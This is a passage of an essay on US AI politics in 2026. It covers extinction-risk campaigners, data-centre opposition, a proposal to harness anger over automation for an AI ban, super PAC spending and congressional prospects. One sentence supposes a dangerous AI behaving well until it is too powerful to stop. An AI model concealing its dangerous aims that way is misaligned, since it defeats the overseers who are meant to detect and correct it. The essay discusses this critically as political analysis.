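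### Why the causes cooperate only in part

If a county refuses a data centre and the company builds it in the next state instead, the residents get what they wanted but the risk of extinction is unchanged. Some analysts expect this kind of relocation, according to the Free Press Journal.

Campaigners on jobs and surveillance also want different things from people who fear misalignment. An alignment researcher might call an AI that obeyed its owner perfectly a technical success, but that AI could still put a translator out of work and help the police track her movements. A law that protected the translator's job would do little to control a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

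Some critics of the industry also distrust the message about extinction. Wennerberg went to a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx and asked why the two kinds of protester had so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound powerful and distracts from ordinary harms. On this view, a march against extinction helps to advertise the companies.

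The news site TPM calls fear of extinction and opposition to data centres "two distinct channels of opposition". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks data centres stand for a wider fear of losing work to AI. His organisation would benefit from that reading of the vote, but Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, also heard voters complain that the world was moving out of their control. Many people probably have both worries, which makes them potential allies, but a campaign still has to choose what to ask for.

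The demand for a national pause on AI development could appeal to both groups. William Lawrence, a newly elected Democrat from Michigan, opposed local data centres and called for such a pause, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt the most advanced AI development. The campaign costs at least $1 million and is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

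### Using anger over automation

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, propose a more calculated alliance. They start from an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that preventing small AI accidents might make extinction more likely, because the public won't support a ban until it has seen AI do harm. On this view, it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win a ban.

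Sterri and Skjelbred doubt it is right to expose people to serious harm for such an uncertain benefit. They also think the plan could fail, because companies might dismiss a small accident as a glitch, and a very dangerous AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

They suggest using job losses instead. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions could unite them behind a demand to freeze AI research, which would protect jobs and, as a side effect, humanity. The losses would have to come fast, because otherwise some workers would find new jobs, governments would placate others with concessions, and the rest might blame themselves for not retraining. The paper concludes that people who want a ban might, for now, have to support faster automation and oppose policies that cushion its effects, such as a universal basic income.

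They acknowledge several difficulties:

- Mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, raise the risk of war, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI.
- Workers would hardly trust campaigners who had helped to automate their jobs. Some campaigners would have to speed up automation while others organised the backlash, and the plan could collapse if the public found out.
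- Dangerous AI might arrive before automation had caused enough anger.

On the last point, they reply that investors want profits, so companies will probably automate many ordinary jobs before they build anything that threatens humanity. I doubt this, because investors also pay for expected profits, and AI companies are already automating parts of their own research.

The ethical problem also seems worse than they acknowledge. They argue that society generally lets firms replace workers with machines. But society allows this partly because it expects most people to benefit eventually. It also usually offers some help to those who lose their jobs, and this plan would deliberately withhold that help.

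Events in 2026 suggest that it may not be necessary either. Voters turned against data centres without mass unemployment, and the break-in at Hugging Face gave politicians a warning without anyone arranging it. OpenAI called the break-in an outlier, much as Sterri and Skjelbred would have predicted, but within weeks Sanders was using it to argue for a ban.

### The campaign for faster development

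The main political organisation on the other side is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that Greg Brockman and his wife are also among its biggest donors.

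Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. The contest was therefore partly between two groups of AI companies and investors. Estimates of the two sides' spending differ because they count different things. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyses federal election records, while *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) uses Public First's own figure for its spending.

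| Source | Spending counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | Both networks, congressional primaries | $50.7 million |
| Stan | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future, midterms | at least $54 million |
| NDTV Profit | Public First, midterms | more than $63 million |

If the last two figures are right, the side that wanted more regulation spent more. The largest AI donors also gave heavily to general party politics. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, but much of that may have had nothing to do with AI rules.

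The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. After a backlash from OpenAI employees, Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation he had planned.

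In the general election, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The comparison is weak evidence of the money's effect because Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats. If 40 of its candidates each had a 98% chance of winning without its help and the other eight each had a 25% chance, we would expect about 41 to win. In South Carolina's Senate race, a super PAC linked to the network spent $4.8 million on a Republican. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost.

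#### China and the cost of delay

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argues that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. This is a serious objection to an American pause that China didn't join, especially for anyone who fears what a dictatorship could do with obedient AI. It is weaker against a treaty if both countries could verify compliance. It also does little to answer concerns about misalignment, because an AI that nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it first.

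The administration has not always acted as if it were in such a race. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

The other main argument is that delay would lead to avoidable deaths. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody slowed it down, "a form of murder". Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year by speeding up medicine. A one-year pause would then lead to a million deaths. But with eight billion people alive, the pause would save more lives than that in expectation if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. So the argument is strong only if the danger is very small or a pause would hardly reduce it. A pause could even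 increase the danger if it gave less careful developers the lead. The number of deaths from a pause also depends on whether it would stop specialised medical AI or only the most advanced general systems.

Some advocates of light regulation accept new rules. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono expects in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the threat of a presidential veto could produce modest rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC says he has no power to override state law.

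### What moved the politicians

Sanders announced his bill five days before Jacob Coxon's public resignation and nine days before Amodei's essay, so neither can have prompted it. His office cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and promises by AI companies to pause if their technology became too dangerous. These may not be his real reasons. NDTV says he was calling for a pause "again", so the incidents may have strengthened a view he already had.

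The idea of a ban on superintelligence probably came from campaigners. The Future of Life Institute had called for one almost a year earlier, with Bannon among the signatories, and it later gave both Bannon and Sanders a platform to speak. Sanders could have thought of a ban himself, but after an alarming event it is easier to adopt an existing demand that has famous supporters.

Company statements seem to have influenced the White House accord more than the protests did. In mid-September Trump called the warnings exaggerated. He signed the accord later that month, after the companies' leaders had asked for a slower pace. Its terms are close to what those leaders were already offering and far from what protesters wanted.

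Party competition best explains politicians' sudden interest in data centres. Trump supported them, most voters didn't want one nearby, and Democrats could use this against Republicans who found it hard to break with him. Potential presidential candidates for 2028 also hurried to publish AI plans in September. The local ballot measures are better evidence that the public drove a change in policy, since voters decided them directly and Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

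Congress has so far made more progress on electricity costs than on extinction risk. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes measures to protect customers from the energy costs of data centres. A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to pass. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Even if they all agreed, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

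More modest proposals have a better chance. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is also rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That provision is hard to attribute to anger about data centres, because it deals with the process that people who expect an intelligence explosion fear most. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the provision.
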